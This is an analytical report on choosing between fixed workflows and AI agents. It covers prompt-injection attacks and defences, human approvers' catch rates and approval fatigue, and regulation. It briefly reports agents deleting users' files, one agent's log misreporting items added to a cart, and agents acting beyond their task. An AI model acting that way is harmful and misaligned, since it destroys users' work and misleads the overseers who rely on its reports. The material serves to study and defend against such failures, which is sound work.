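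Mistakes are also easiest to undo when the agent cannot reach the backup. In November 2026, Claude deleted law professor William Baude's syllabus and a year of lecture notes while handling a request to renumber pages. According to Cross, the files were recoverable only because Dropbox kept earlier versions outside Claude's reach. But some actions can't be reliably undone. The insurer can restore a database, but it can't unsend a letter and may never recover a payment, so it should put its strictest limits on steps 9 and 10.

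All these protections work with either design, but a fixed workflow starts with an advantage because it can only take the actions in its code. An agent with a tool that runs any command can do anything its account allows. If the insurer instead gives the agent a few narrow tools, such as one that pays a single claim up to the limit, the agent can still choose the order of its steps but can do little more harm than the workflow.

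### When an attacker chooses the case

The mistakes described so far come from chance or difficult claims, but people can also cause them deliberately. In *prompt injection*, someone puts text in an email or web page to make a model act against its user's wishes. A fraudster might hide such text in an attachment so that the claims agent pays a claim it should reject.

Such an attack breaks the probability argument, because the attacker chooses which cases the system receives. Suppose one in 10,000 possible emails would make the agent pay wrongly. A test of 3,000 randomly chosen emails has a 74% chance of missing all of these. If it does, the tester would conclude that the failure rate is below 0.1%. That would be correct for random emails, but a fraudster who found one that worked could send it 100 times and succeed each time. The product rule fails for the same reason, since a 95% success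 rate on ordinary claims does not apply to a claim designed to make the system fail.

In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025), Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues doubt that general-purpose agents built on current kinds of models can offer reliable protection against prompt injection. They recommend limiting the agent so that untrusted text it has read cannot trigger harmful actions. They describe six ways to do this. In one, a model chooses from a fixed list of actions without seeing their results. In another, a separate model without tools reads each document and returns only a yes or no.

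Another of their patterns fixes the plan before the model reads any untrusted text. For example, an assistant asked to send today's schedule to the user's boss first commits to reading the calendar and then emailing the boss at a known address. Malicious text in a calendar entry could change the content of the email, but could not add a recipient or call another tool.

In CaMeL, a 2025 system by Debenedetti and colleagues, a model that sees only the user's request writes a program for the whole task. When the program needs information from an untrusted document, a second model with no tools extracts it. An interpreter runs the program and enforces rules about where the extracted values can go.

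The claims workflow already has this protection, because programmers wrote its steps before any email arrived. No text in an attachment can make it skip the date check or pay into a different account, provided the account number comes from the policy database. Hostile text could still affect the values the model returns, such as the amount at step 5 or the judgement on coverage at step 7. The workflow would then follow the correct steps but pay too much or pay a claim that the policy doesn't cover, though a payment limit would cap the loss.

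### What fixed plans cost in usefulness

For other kinds of work, fixing the plan can make a system useless. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) contains 60 tasks in shopping, software projects and daily life that all require an agent to change its plan partway through. Each task also includes a harmless instruction that the agent needs to follow, like a shop's request to log in before paying. The table shows some of the results with GPT-4o.

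| Defence | How it limits the agent | Tasks completed without an attack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 53.3% | 37.8% |
| CaMeL | Fixes the whole program in advance | 0% | 0% |
| Tool Filter | Chooses the permitted tools in advance | 8.3% | 4.2% |
| Progent | Updates tool permissions during the task | 6.7% | 1.7% |
| DRIFT | Plans in advance, but can approve changes | 30.0% | 0.8% |

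CaMeL stopped every attack but completed none of the tasks, and the result was the same with three other models. Progent allows changes, but the right permissions were hard to set when there were many tools, and it blocked most of the useful tools late in the task.

Li and colleagues chose tasks that a fixed plan cannot handle, so these results are close to a worst case. On AgentDojo, an older set of tasks, CaMeL stopped nearly all attacks and remained useful, but only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require a change of plan. How much a fixed plan limits a system's usefulness therefore depends mainly on how often the work departs from what the planner expected. Such departures might be rare in ordinary travel claims, but an emailed claim for two travellers on two policies would probably have to go to a clerk.

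A designer can reduce the loss of performance by writing more branches into the plan. Foerster and colleagues generated plans with about 40 branches, which kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models on computer tasks.

*Secure-CUA* (Choudhary, Christodorescu and colleagues, 2026) kept much more by fixing only one action at a time. The system covers the untrusted parts of the screen, such as customer reviews and advertisements, before the model decides what to do. For its next action, the model then writes a short program that specifies what to ask about the covered content and how to use the answer. If the task is to copy a review into a product's description, the review can supply the text but cannot change which field receives it. After the action, the model sees the new screen, again with the untrusted parts covered, and writes another program.

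Choudhary and colleagues tested this on 400 website tasks with three recent models, running each task five times. Their system completed 53.6% of the tasks on average, compared with 55.1% for an agent without the defence and 13.2% for a version of CaMeL that planned the whole task in advance. These tests included no attacks. The security claim rests on a proof that assumes the software correctly identifies every untrusted part of the screen.

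If that assumption holds, protection against hostile instructions does not require a fixed order of steps. The claims agent could decide what to do next after each result, as long as it committed to each action before reading any text from outside. None of these defences would detect a forged receipt for 180 euros, because reading the amount on the receipt is part of the plan.

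## What human approvers catch and miss

A forged receipt can pass every automated check, and no database records whether a policy's wording covers an unusual event. An insurer might therefore add an *approver*, a person who must consent before an action takes effect. Like an automated check, an approver has a catch rate and a false alarm rate, but takes far longer.

With moderate checks on all five of the model's steps, about 54 of every 1,000 claims are still wrong when they reach the insurer's approver. All the figures for the approver are assumptions. If the approver catches 60% of the wrong claims, about 32 are stopped and 21 go out. If the approver catches 20%, about 11 are stopped and 43 go out. If the approver also rejects 5% of the correct claims, that adds about 47 false alarms, more than the number of wrong claims stopped in either case.

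At three minutes per claim, the review takes 50 hours. At 30 euros an hour, it pays for itself only if a wrong claim costs at least 47 euros at the higher catch rate, or 140 euros at the lower one. The ordinary mistakes assumed earlier cost 40 euros each, so catching them would not justify the approver's time at either rate.

### How many mistakes people catch

In recent experiments, human approvers' catch rates ranged from 14% to 82%. In *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), 2,784 people checked greenhouse-gas figures that an AI had supposedly copied from company reports. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) asked 80 volunteers to approve or deny an agent's requests, such as sending a file to an auditor. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), people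 from outside the software industry supervised an assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. The largest test of an agent's permission prompts, reported in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), had 1,053 paid testers work with a coding agent. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command.

| Experiment | Wrong items among those reviewed | Share caught |
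|---|---|---|
| Beck and colleagues | 4 of 7 | 31% to 82%, depending on the error |
| Hossain and colleagues | 6 of 12 | 45% to 76%, depending on the display |
| Yan, approval of every action | 7 of 18 | 60% |
| Anthropic | 1 per session | 14% |

People caught the smallest share where wrong items were rarest, as we'd expect if they look less carefully when nearly everything is fine. The insurer's approver would see one wrong claim in about 19. But these experiments also differ in their tasks, their participants and what they count as wrong. Yan counted any action beyond the assigned task as wrong, including a call to the airport to confirm a flight, which 88% of participants approved. Some of them probably thought the call was a good idea.

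Yan also tested whether fewer prompts help. In one group, a model let eight necessary actions through, and people reviewed only the other ten, seven of which went beyond the task. They spent about 12 seconds on each decision and blocked 54% of the unwanted actions. People who reviewed every action spent about eight seconds on each and blocked 60%. Fewer prompts didn't raise the catch rate, at least in a session with only about two minutes of decisions.

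Approvers may miss more in longer sessions. Anthropic's testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this loss of attention *approval fatigue*. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review when they were short of time. In a survey of 16 users for *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), three read prompts carefully, and 13 chose "Always Allow" to make the prompts go away.

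### Trust in the system and errors that are hard to see

*Automation bias* is the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount evidence against it. In an experiment by Beck and colleagues, people with a more favourable view of AI missed more of its errors. Participants who had to correct each figure they rejected also rejected fewer figures, so they missed more errors but raised fewer false alarms. A small bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants made no clear difference. Whether the first three figures were all right or all wrong did not matter either, so people did not adjust their trust to a short track record.

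Automation bias may be weaker among people doing their own jobs. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) lists nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. The nine often used online workers with no stake in the task, while the four all used experts doing familiar work. An experienced claims clerk might therefore do better than the participants in these experiments. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that the strength of the bias varies with the task, the interface and whether people have to answer for their decisions.

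Whether an approver catches an error depends as much on the kind of error as on the approver. Participants in the greenhouse-gas experiment caught 82% of misspelled figures and about 77% of figures from the wrong year or category. They caught 31% of the errors that required understanding the reporting rules. At the insurer, a misread amount on a receipt resembles the misspelled figures, and a wrong judgement on coverage at step 7 resembles the errors that required understanding the rules.

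Automatic checks can lower the approver's catch rate without making the approver less attentive. Suppose half of all mistakes are easy to see and half are hard, and the approver catches 80% of the easy ones and 31% of the hard ones, or about 56% overall. If earlier checks remove 99% of the easy mistakes and 80% of the hard ones, nearly all the remaining mistakes are hard, and the approver catches only 33% of them. The claims still end up with fewer mistakes, but a catch rate measured before the checks were in place would be much too high for the mistakes the approver now sees.

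In Anthropic's test, too, people mostly stopped commands that software also blocked. The automatic check blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (89%), and the testers stopped 143. The testers stopped only six (5%) of the 116 commands that the check missed, so adding them as a second check would have raised the catch rate by less than one percentage point.

### What the approver gets to see

Hossain and colleagues varied the information on the screen. Each participant saw one of four displays and made 12 decisions.

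| What the approver saw | Unsafe requests caught | Safe requests refused | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 45.0% | 8.3% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 56.7% | 10.0% | 23 seconds |
| The details, the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 67.5% | 12.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with the relevant steps linked to the consequence | 75.8% | 14.2% | 33 seconds |

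More information made people refuse more requests, both safe and unsafe, but it also made their approval a better sign that a request was safe. Approval multiplied the odds that a request was safe by 1.7 when people saw the short description and by 3.6 when they saw the linked display. Most of this gain came from the extra facts, and the linked display's advantage over the plain log could be due to chance. Even with the linked display, people approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests.

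The linked display also depends on software that finds the relevant steps. In the experiment, the displayed consequences were always correct, but in a separate test the software detected 89.2% of violations. An approver would get no warning about the other 10.8%.

An approver who sees only the model's own account of its work is worse placed to catch errors, because the account may contain the same errors. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes a participant who used an agent to order food. The agent's log listed three items as added to the cart, and the participant believed it, but the cart contained only two. In a later study, 12 people found errors faster with a redesigned display, but their accuracy hardly improved, and they were more confident when they missed an error. Participants who accepted wrong answers often said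 the agent's process had looked reasonable.

Real incidents suggest the same weakness. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) finds that user review contributed to 105 of 290 reported problems with agents and files. In 80 cases, the agent's actions were approved automatically. In 31, the prompts were uninformative because they showed a command but not its effect on the files. A prompt telling the insurer's approver "Pay 130 euros for delayed baggage, all checks passed" would have the same fault. The approver would need the receipts and the policy wording to notice that the airline had already refunded 80 euros.

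### What a 97% approval rate shows

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can ask for approval before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that users approve 97% of these prompts, and an earlier article put the figure at 93%. A high approval rate could mean that people aren't reading the prompts, or that nearly all the requests are harmless.

The approval rate alone doesn't show whether users are reviewing requests carefully. Suppose 10 of 1,000 requests are harmful. An attentive user might refuse nine of them and 21 harmless ones, while a careless user might refuse one of them and 29 harmless ones. Both approve 97% of requests, but the attentive user catches 90% of the harmful ones and the careless user catches 10%.

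Other evidence points to inattention, though it doesn't show how much. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, so they push back when there is something to discuss. But a plan may be unsatisfactory more often than a single command. The planted commands are better evidence, because every one was dangerous and the testers still approved 86% of them. However, the testers were working in a test environment, with none of their own projects at risk. Anthropic published the result to explain why it was replacing most prompts with its automatic check. Its earlier article advised against substituting that check for careful human review where the stakes are high.

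Reviewers also approve more often as they gain experience. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of code that AI agents had submitted to public software projects. The reviewers approved 27.9% of the code in the earliest tenth of their reviews and 42.4% in the latest. Their comments on specific lines fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell during this period, so the reviewers had not become more lenient in general.

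Yu and colleagues think habituation is the most likely explanation, because reviewers who had merely learned to trust the agents should have kept inspecting the code as closely. But the agents received updates during the study, and better code would also lead to more approvals and fewer comments. The two explanations are hard to separate without a measure of code quality.

Experienced users may also supervise differently. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Yet users also interrupted the agent more often as they gained experience, with interruptions rising from 5% of turns to around 9%. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each action to watching and stepping in.

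The interruptions do not measure how many errors these users catch, partly because users have more chances to interrupt an agent that no longer waits for approval. The most common reason for interrupting, in 32% of cases, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. In another 17%, Claude was slow or doing too much.

### One careful review or ten quick ones

Suppose the insurer's approver has three minutes for each claim. The approver could spend 18 seconds on each of the ten steps, or review the whole claim once, just before the letter and the payment go out. Assume a quick look catches 20% of the mistakes it could reveal, and the full review catches 60%.

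If every mistake were visible at all ten steps, and each quick look were an independent chance to notice it, the quick looks would catch 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%, of the mistakes, more than the full review. But the approver can spot a misread receipt only at step 5, when comparing it with the extracted amounts. At step 6, the approver sees a correct sum of wrong amounts. If each mistake is visible at only one step, ten quick looks catch just 20% of them. Quick looks would beat the full review only if the approver had at least five independent chances to catch each mistake.

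Reviewing all ten steps also makes a false alarm more likely. If the approver wrongly rejects 5% of correct steps, 40% of correct claims get stopped at least once, compared with 5% for a single review with the same false alarm rate.

Some mistakes are not visible at any single step. In an example from Hossain and colleagues, a user asks an agent to reconcile invoices and send the auditor only the totals. The agent copies the raw invoice rows into a file, then asks to send that file to the auditor. The tool, the recipient and the file name all look fine. To see the problem, an approver has to know what the user asked for and how the agent made the file.

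The approver does not have to see every claim. The table compares three arrangements for 1,000 claims, 54 of which are wrong, on the assumption that a ten-minute review catches 90% of mistakes.

| Arrangement | Approver's time | Wrong claims stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Ten 18-second looks at every claim | 50 hours | 11 |
| One three-minute review of every claim before the letter and payment | 50 hours | 32 |
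| One ten-minute review of every tenth claim | 17 hours | 5 |

Requiring approval before irreversible actions makes the most sense where such actions are rare. In Anthropic's study of agents that its customers had built, only 0.8% of actions appeared to be irreversible. In the claims process, every payment is hard to reverse, so this rule still means one review per claim. The insurer could instead review only payments above a certain amount. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer who similarly lets the agent write his own code without approvals but checks each of its reviews of other people's code.

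A review just before payment comes too late if an early mistake has spoiled hours of work. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) calculated where to place checks by weighing the time each one takes against the time needed to redo work after an error. In their experiment with 48 people, checks along the way cut the total time by 13.54% compared with one check at the end, and 81% of participants preferred them. Checking along the way matters less for the insurer, because software can redo the ten steps quickly.

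Reviewing a sample of claims stops few mistakes, but it lets the insurer estimate how many there are. If five of 100 thoroughly reviewed claims are wrong, the true error rate is probably between 2% and 11%. The sample can also include claims that the usual approver has already passed, which shows what mistakes that person misses.

Live monitoring works only if a person can react before the damage is done. Someone watching the payment queue could stop an agent that had started to pay the same customer repeatedly, but would probably not notice one wrong payment of 130 euros among hundreds. When Claude Code deleted 48,000 files, there was almost no time to react.

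People can also set rules beforehand, but they often put off the decision. Yan had a third group choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the unwanted actions they were asked about. Overall, this group blocked only 40% of unwanted actions. Software-enforced limits can reduce prompts more reliably. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), Anthropic found that automatically approving actions inside a *sandbox*, a sealed-off part of the computer, cut Claude Code's prompts by 84%.

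The insurer can measure the approver's catch rate directly under any arrangement. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends planting wrong proposals among the real ones, blocking them before they can take effect, and tracking how long approvals take and how often people refuse. Fifty planted claims would be enough to tell a catch rate of 60% from one of 20%. Approvers may also pay more attention if they know some claims are planted.

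### What Article 14 requires

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems that it classes as high-risk. Article 14, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. These overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override its decisions and stop it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) quotes the article's requirement that overseers also stay aware of automation bias, the tendency of "automatically relying or over-relying on the output". Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

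Article 14 does not generally require a person to approve each decision. The main exception is remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, where two people usually have to confirm a match before anyone acts on it. For other systems, it may be enough for a person to monitor the system and be able to intervene, depending on the risk. The article sets no minimum catch rate, so a company could meet the article's design requirements and still have approvers who overlook most errors.

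High-risk systems include those used for certain listed purposes, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and some AI in products covered by EU safety laws. The list includes risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance, but not settling travel claims, so Article 14 probably would not apply to the insurer's process.

The article does not apply to anyone yet. The rules for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment that year postponed them. They now start on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), and in August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. The amendment, the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), attributes the postponement to delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national enforcement bodies.

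Anthropic argues that laws should not require people to approve every action an agent takes, because this would slow work down without necessarily making it safer. Anthropic sells agents, so it has a commercial interest in avoiding such laws, but the experiments on approval fatigue support its argument.

### Approvers who catch few errors

Apart from catching errors, an approver may be wanted so that somebody is responsible for each decision. A clerk who signs off every claim can answer to a customer or a court even if the clerk catches almost nothing, while an automatic check that blocks 89% of dangerous commands cannot.

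According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, responsibility is assigned fairly only if the decision can be traced to a person who understood the system and could influence it. A clerk with 18 seconds and a one-line summary does not meet that condition. Elish, in a paper that *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) cites, calls a person in this position a *moral crumple zone*, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. The clerk takes the blame for a system that somebody else designed, while the insurer may believe it has a safeguard. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* notes that when approvals are a formality, an agent has more autonomy in practice than the company's policy states.

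Still, an approver with a low catch rate can be worth the cost. If one claim in 1,000 contains a mistake that would lose the insurer 50,000 euros, an approver who catches 20% of these mistakes saves an average of 10,000 euros per 1,000 claims, for 1,500 euros of their time. A payment limit would prevent many large losses more cheaply, but it can't stop the insurer from wrongly refusing to cover an emergency operation.

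An approver with a low catch rate can also discover a fault that keeps recurring. Suppose the program applies the limit before the deductible. An approver who notices the underpayment 20% of the time, independently on each claim, has an 89% chance of noticing it at least once in the first ten affected claims. The calculation is the same as for ten quick looks at one claim, but it holds better here because every affected claim shows the same fault. An engineer can then correct the program for all later claims, if the approver has a way to report the fault and somebody acts on the report.

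## How builders choose between a workflow and an agent

Companies mostly limit their agents to short runs. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) surveyed 306 people who build agents and interviewed the teams behind 20 systems. Of the deployed agents in the survey, 68% run at most ten steps before a person has to intervene, and 47% run at most four. In 16 of the 20 interview cases, developers had fixed the sequence of tasks in advance, so many of these "agents" are fixed workflows with a small agent inside. For example, one team's system for insurance approvals always looks up the coverage, then reviews the medical need, then identifies risks, and an agent has some freedom within each stage.

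### What the survey measured

The 68% is a share of 60 systems, or about 41, although Trooskens and colleagues cite it together with the number 306. Only 86 responses concerned a system in production or a pilot, and 60 of those answered the question about steps. Even if the 60 were a random sample, the true share could be anywhere from 56% to 79%.

Pan and colleagues advertised the survey at a summit and a meetup on agents, in an online course at Berkeley, and on LinkedIn, Discord and X. They found interviewees through professional contacts and similar events. Because the sample was not random, they advise against treating the percentages as fixed estimates of how common each practice is.

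The question asked how many "steps or cycles" can run until the system needs input from its user, and each respondent had to decide what counted as a step. Some tasks take only six steps, so a low answer doesn't necessarily mean that anyone restricted the agent.

Data from 2026 support the same conclusion but are less complete. For *Agentic AI in Industry*, Alvanakis Apostolou, Bosch and Holmström Olsson (2026) interviewed 16 practitioners at 12 companies about AI in software development. The most advanced use in production was an assistant at seven companies, agents for narrow tasks such as code review at four, and several agents working together at one. Four companies had experimental systems more advanced than those they used in production. The obstacles were that agents lacked company knowledge and that nobody could check their output at scale.

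In surveys by companies that sell AI products, the share of organisations using agents depends heavily on how an agent is defined. In ChapsVision's *The State of Enterprise Agentic AI in 2026 Report*, 51% of respondents said they had agents in production, but only 24% had what ChapsVision counted as a true agent. Anthropic's *How enterprises are building AI agents in 2026* reports that 57% of organisations use agents for multi-stage work, which may or may not follow a fixed order. Human involvement remains common. According to a Dynatrace survey cited in *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026), people verify 69% of agents' decisions in large enterprises. PPC Land reports a survey in which only 4% of teams let agents act without any human approval.

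### Why common practice is weak evidence

Suppose 80 teams build fixed workflows, 20 build agents, and half of each group succeed. Then 80% of the systems in use are fixed workflows, the same share as in the 20 interviews, even though the two designs succeeded equally often. Comparing the designs also requires knowing how many attempts at each failed, but Pan and colleagues studied systems that had reached at least a pilot.

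Only 39% of the teams had compared their agent with a non-agent alternative, such as older software or people doing the work. Developers may choose a fixed order of steps for reasons unrelated to accuracy. Pan and colleagues observe that many teams adapted an existing business process, which already had an order.

Prototypes in the survey run more steps than deployed systems. Pan and colleagues conclude that teams deliberately restrict their agents before deploying them. But they did not follow the same systems over time, so the more ambitious prototypes may never reach deployment. That would be some evidence against long unsupervised runs, at least with the models of 2025.

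*The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities* (2026) attributes the short runs to the models used, which were not yet reliable enough for longer ones. The teams Pan and colleagues interviewed used models such as Claude Sonnet 4 and o3. Since then, the longest time horizons have grown from about two hours to 27 hours. If unreliable models were the main reason for short runs, a new survey should find longer ones. Pan and colleagues think teams may instead continue to involve humans by choice, and their data can't show which explanation is right.

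### Advice from companies that sell the tools

Salesforce tells software architects to first ask whether they can specify the whole path in advance. If they can, it recommends its ordinary automation tools and calls using an agent an "anti-pattern". If they can't, the recommendation depends on how many competing goals the process has. Its example of a hybrid is claims processing, where an agent plans and ordinary code changes the records. For claims where the system must also weigh fraud, compliance and customer satisfaction, and nobody can specify the path, it recommends a product that gives the agent more of the planning. It also advises human approval for irreversible actions such as payments. Salesforce sells a product for each of these cases, so it has little reason to favour one design, but it also has little reason to advise against buying any of them.

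IBM, whose watsonx Orchestrate also runs both designs, says more bluntly that agents "do not execute." It warns that words such as "never" and "must" in an agent's instructions only make the agent more likely to comply, and that leading models reach only 70% to 80% accuracy when following several constraints at once. Adding one more rule to a prompt that already has forty can make the agent less likely to follow the others. This is a good argument for putting rules in code, but that does not require a fixed workflow, because a payment tool can enforce them just as strictly when an agent calls it.

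AI laboratories usually charge for access to models by the token, and agents tend to use more tokens. Even so, Anthropic's 2024 guide recommends the simplest design that works, adding complexity only when it demonstrably improves the results. It reserves agents for open-ended problems where nobody can predict the number of steps, and warns of higher costs and compounding errors. OpenAI tells builders to confirm that a task meets its criteria for an agent, since otherwise "a deterministic solution may suffice".

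The four companies largely agree that a process people can fully write down doesn't need an agent. The laboratories' advice is somewhat more credible because it could reduce their sales. But Salesforce, IBM and Anthropic all present the rule as a lesson from experience, without an experiment that compares workflows with agents.

### The case against hand-built control flow

Some researchers expect carefully built workflows to become a burden as models improve. They often cite the computer scientist Rich Sutton's "bitter lesson". As Breunig (2025) summarises it in *Does the Bitter Lesson Have Limits?*, building human knowledge into an AI system helps at first, but progress then stalls, and the breakthrough comes from general methods that use more computation. Martin (2025) applies this to software built on language models and quotes Hyung Won Chung of OpenAI, who advises adding the structure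 that today's computing power and data require, then removing it later because it will hold back further improvement.

Martin's later *Agent Harness Design* (Anthropic, 2026) gives an example. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish long tasks too early as it approached the limit of its context window, so engineers added code that cleared the window and started afresh. Claude Opus 4.5 did not tend to finish early, and the extra code became "dead weight". In another example, Claude Opus 4.6 answered 45.3% of the questions in a difficult web-search test, and 61.6% when it could write its own code to filter the results of its tools. Letting the model decide what to read produced a large gain, but a web search has no compulsory steps and no payment at the end, so the gain may not carry over to tasks with either.

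Removing structure can also make results worse. An engineer at Anthropic built a system in which one agent planned an application, a second wrote it one feature at a time and a third tested each feature. The engineer first cut the system back drastically, but the results got worse and it was hard to tell which parts had mattered. The engineer then removed one part at a time. With Opus 4.6, the division into features was no longer necessary, but without the planner the model built simpler applications. The tester was worth its cost only on work that the model could not yet do reliably alone. This evidence comes from a few applications that one person judged, but any builder can use the same method.

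Production teams have had the same problem. Some told Pan and colleagues that a newer model broke workflows they had tuned to an older one, so they kept both models running.

However, only some structure makes up for a model's weaknesses. If the claims program enlarges every receipt because an old model misread small print, a better model makes that step unnecessary. The limit of 500 euros per payment has a different purpose, so the program needs it even with a better model. Martin accepts this distinction and still recommends that users confirm actions that are hard to reverse.

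Better models also make fixed workflows easier to build. Anthropic's *A harness for every task* (2026) describes a feature that lets Claude Code write its own orchestration for a task. According to Anthropic's documentation, the result is a script that people can read and run again. If a model can write such a script in minutes and replace it when a better model arrives, developers have less control flow to build and maintain by hand, although someone still has to test each version.

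### Coverage and what it costs

The multiplication argument gives the chance that a claim is handled correctly once it enters the process. It leaves out coverage, the share of claims the workflow can handle. A workflow can have a low error rate partly because it passes the difficult claims to a person, whose time costs money.

Assume that the insurer's workflow handles 800 of every 1,000 claims and passes the other 200 to staff, who settle them correctly for 20 euros each. With moderate checks on all five model steps, the workflow pays 5.36% of its 800 claims wrongly. Assume also that a wrong payment now costs 400 euros, ten times the earlier figure, because the insurer often can't get the money back. The total is

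$$200 \times 20 + 800 \times 0.0536 \times 400 = 4{,}000 + 17{,}152 = 21{,}152 \text{ euros}$$

An agent that handles all 1,000 claims has no staff costs, so it is cheaper if fewer than about 5.3% of its claims go wrong, other costs being equal. In general, let $c$ be the coverage, $w$ the workflow's error rate on the claims it handles, $S$ the cost of passing a claim to staff and $L$ the cost of an error. The agent is cheaper if its error rate $a$ over all claims satisfies

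$$a < c\,w + (1-c)\,\frac{S}{L}$$

The table shows this break-even error rate for different assumptions.

| Cost of a wrong payment | 50% coverage | 80% coverage | 95% coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 euros | 27.7% | 14.3% | 7.6% |
| 400 euros | 5.2% | 5.3% | 5.3% |
| 4,000 euros | 2.9% | 4.4% | 5.1% |

When a workflow has low coverage, staff must settle many of the claims. This is a strong reason to use an agent if errors cost little, because the insurer would pay staff more than the errors they prevent would cost. Low coverage favours the workflow when errors are expensive, since paying careful staff then costs less than the errors. At 400 euros per error, coverage hardly matters, because a claim costs 20 euros if staff settle it and 21.44 euros in expected errors if the workflow does.

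Using those two figures, the insurer can also consider a third option, which is to have staff settle all 1,000 claims. If staff really made no mistakes, this would cost 20,000 euros, less than the workflow. If they got 1% of claims wrong, each claim they settled would cost 24 euros, and the workflow would be worth having again. Builders who compare only a workflow and an agent can easily miss that neither beats the current arrangement.

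Any other difference in cost per claim shifts the break-even rate by that difference divided by the cost of an error. If the agent's computing costs one euro more per claim, the rate falls from 5.3% to 5.0%. If instead the workflow costs three euros more per claim to build and maintain than the agent, the rate rises from 5.3% to 6.0%.

Measuring the agent's error rate precisely enough is harder. If the agent gets 16 of 300 test claims wrong, or 5.3%, its true error rate is probably between 3.3% and 8.5%, so either design could be cheaper. Estimating the rate to within one percentage point takes about 2,000 claims. The test also has to include the unusual claims in their true proportion. An agent that matches the workflow on the 800 ordinary claims is cheaper overall only if it gets fewer than 5% of the 200 unusual ones wrong.

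### Conditions that favour each design

The formula shows why it matters whether people can list the paths in advance. If they can, the workflow handles close to 100% of cases, staff costs nearly disappear, and the agent is the better choice only if it is more accurate or easier to maintain. If they can't, either the workflow passes many cases to staff or its programmers keep adding branches.

Cheap detection and reversible actions both lower the average cost of an error. If someone detects a share $d$ of errors in time and correcting each one costs $r$, the average error costs $d\,r + (1-d)\,L$, which replaces $L$ in the formula. Suppose the insurer holds payments for a day, finds 90% of the wrong ones and corrects each for five euros. The average error then costs 44.50 euros instead of 400, and the agent's break-even error rate rises from 5.3% to 13.3%, excluding the cost of finding the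 errors. Both designs benefit, but the agent benefits more because the 200 claims that the workflow sends to staff still cost 20 euros each.

Builders need to consider the worst possible error separately because a rare loss, such as the deleted policy database, can outweigh the ordinary mistakes. An agent that gets 4.3% of claims wrong would save the insurer about four euros per claim, but an extra one in 100,000 chance of losing 400,000 euros on each claim would cancel that saving. Testing would need about 300,000 claims without such a loss to rule out that chance, so it is more practical to limit in code what the agent can do. If no such limit exists, the insurer should choose the workflow.

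### Payroll, coding, research and a medical referral

These conditions lead to different designs for four other kinds of work.

| Task | Paths known in advance? | Errors cheap to detect? | Actions reversible? | Suitable design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payroll | Yes | Mostly | Partly | Ordinary code |
| Coding with good tests | No | Yes | Yes, until release | Agent |
| Open-ended research | No | No | Yes, until someone acts on the findings | Agent with a fixed check at the end |
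| Medical referral | Partly | No | Often not | Fixed workflow with a model and a clinician |

Payroll hardly needs a model, because the inputs are already numbers in a database, and the law and the contracts determine the calculation. If a company has 500 employees and an agent pays each one correctly 99.9% of the time, there is a 39% chance each month that somebody gets the wrong pay. A model could still help with tasks outside the calculation, such as turning an emailed sick note into an entry that a clerk confirms. When ordinary code does the calculation, the main danger is a wrong tax rule, which would affect everyone at once, so the company should compare each month's totals with the previous month's before sending the money.

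Coding is the reverse. Anthropic points out that nobody can predict how many files a change will affect, while automated tests show whether the result works. Suppose an agent succeeds in 60% of attempts, each attempt costs two euros, and the tests catch every failure. If attempts are independent, a working change costs 3.33 euros on average, so the failures add only 1.33 euros. Among the 20 interview cases, the only system that explored without a fixed path also worked on code, moving it to a new version of a data-processing program in a sandbox with strict tests. However, tests can miss faults. Developers should therefore keep the last stage fixed, so that the agent cannot edit the tests it has to pass and a person reviews the code before release.

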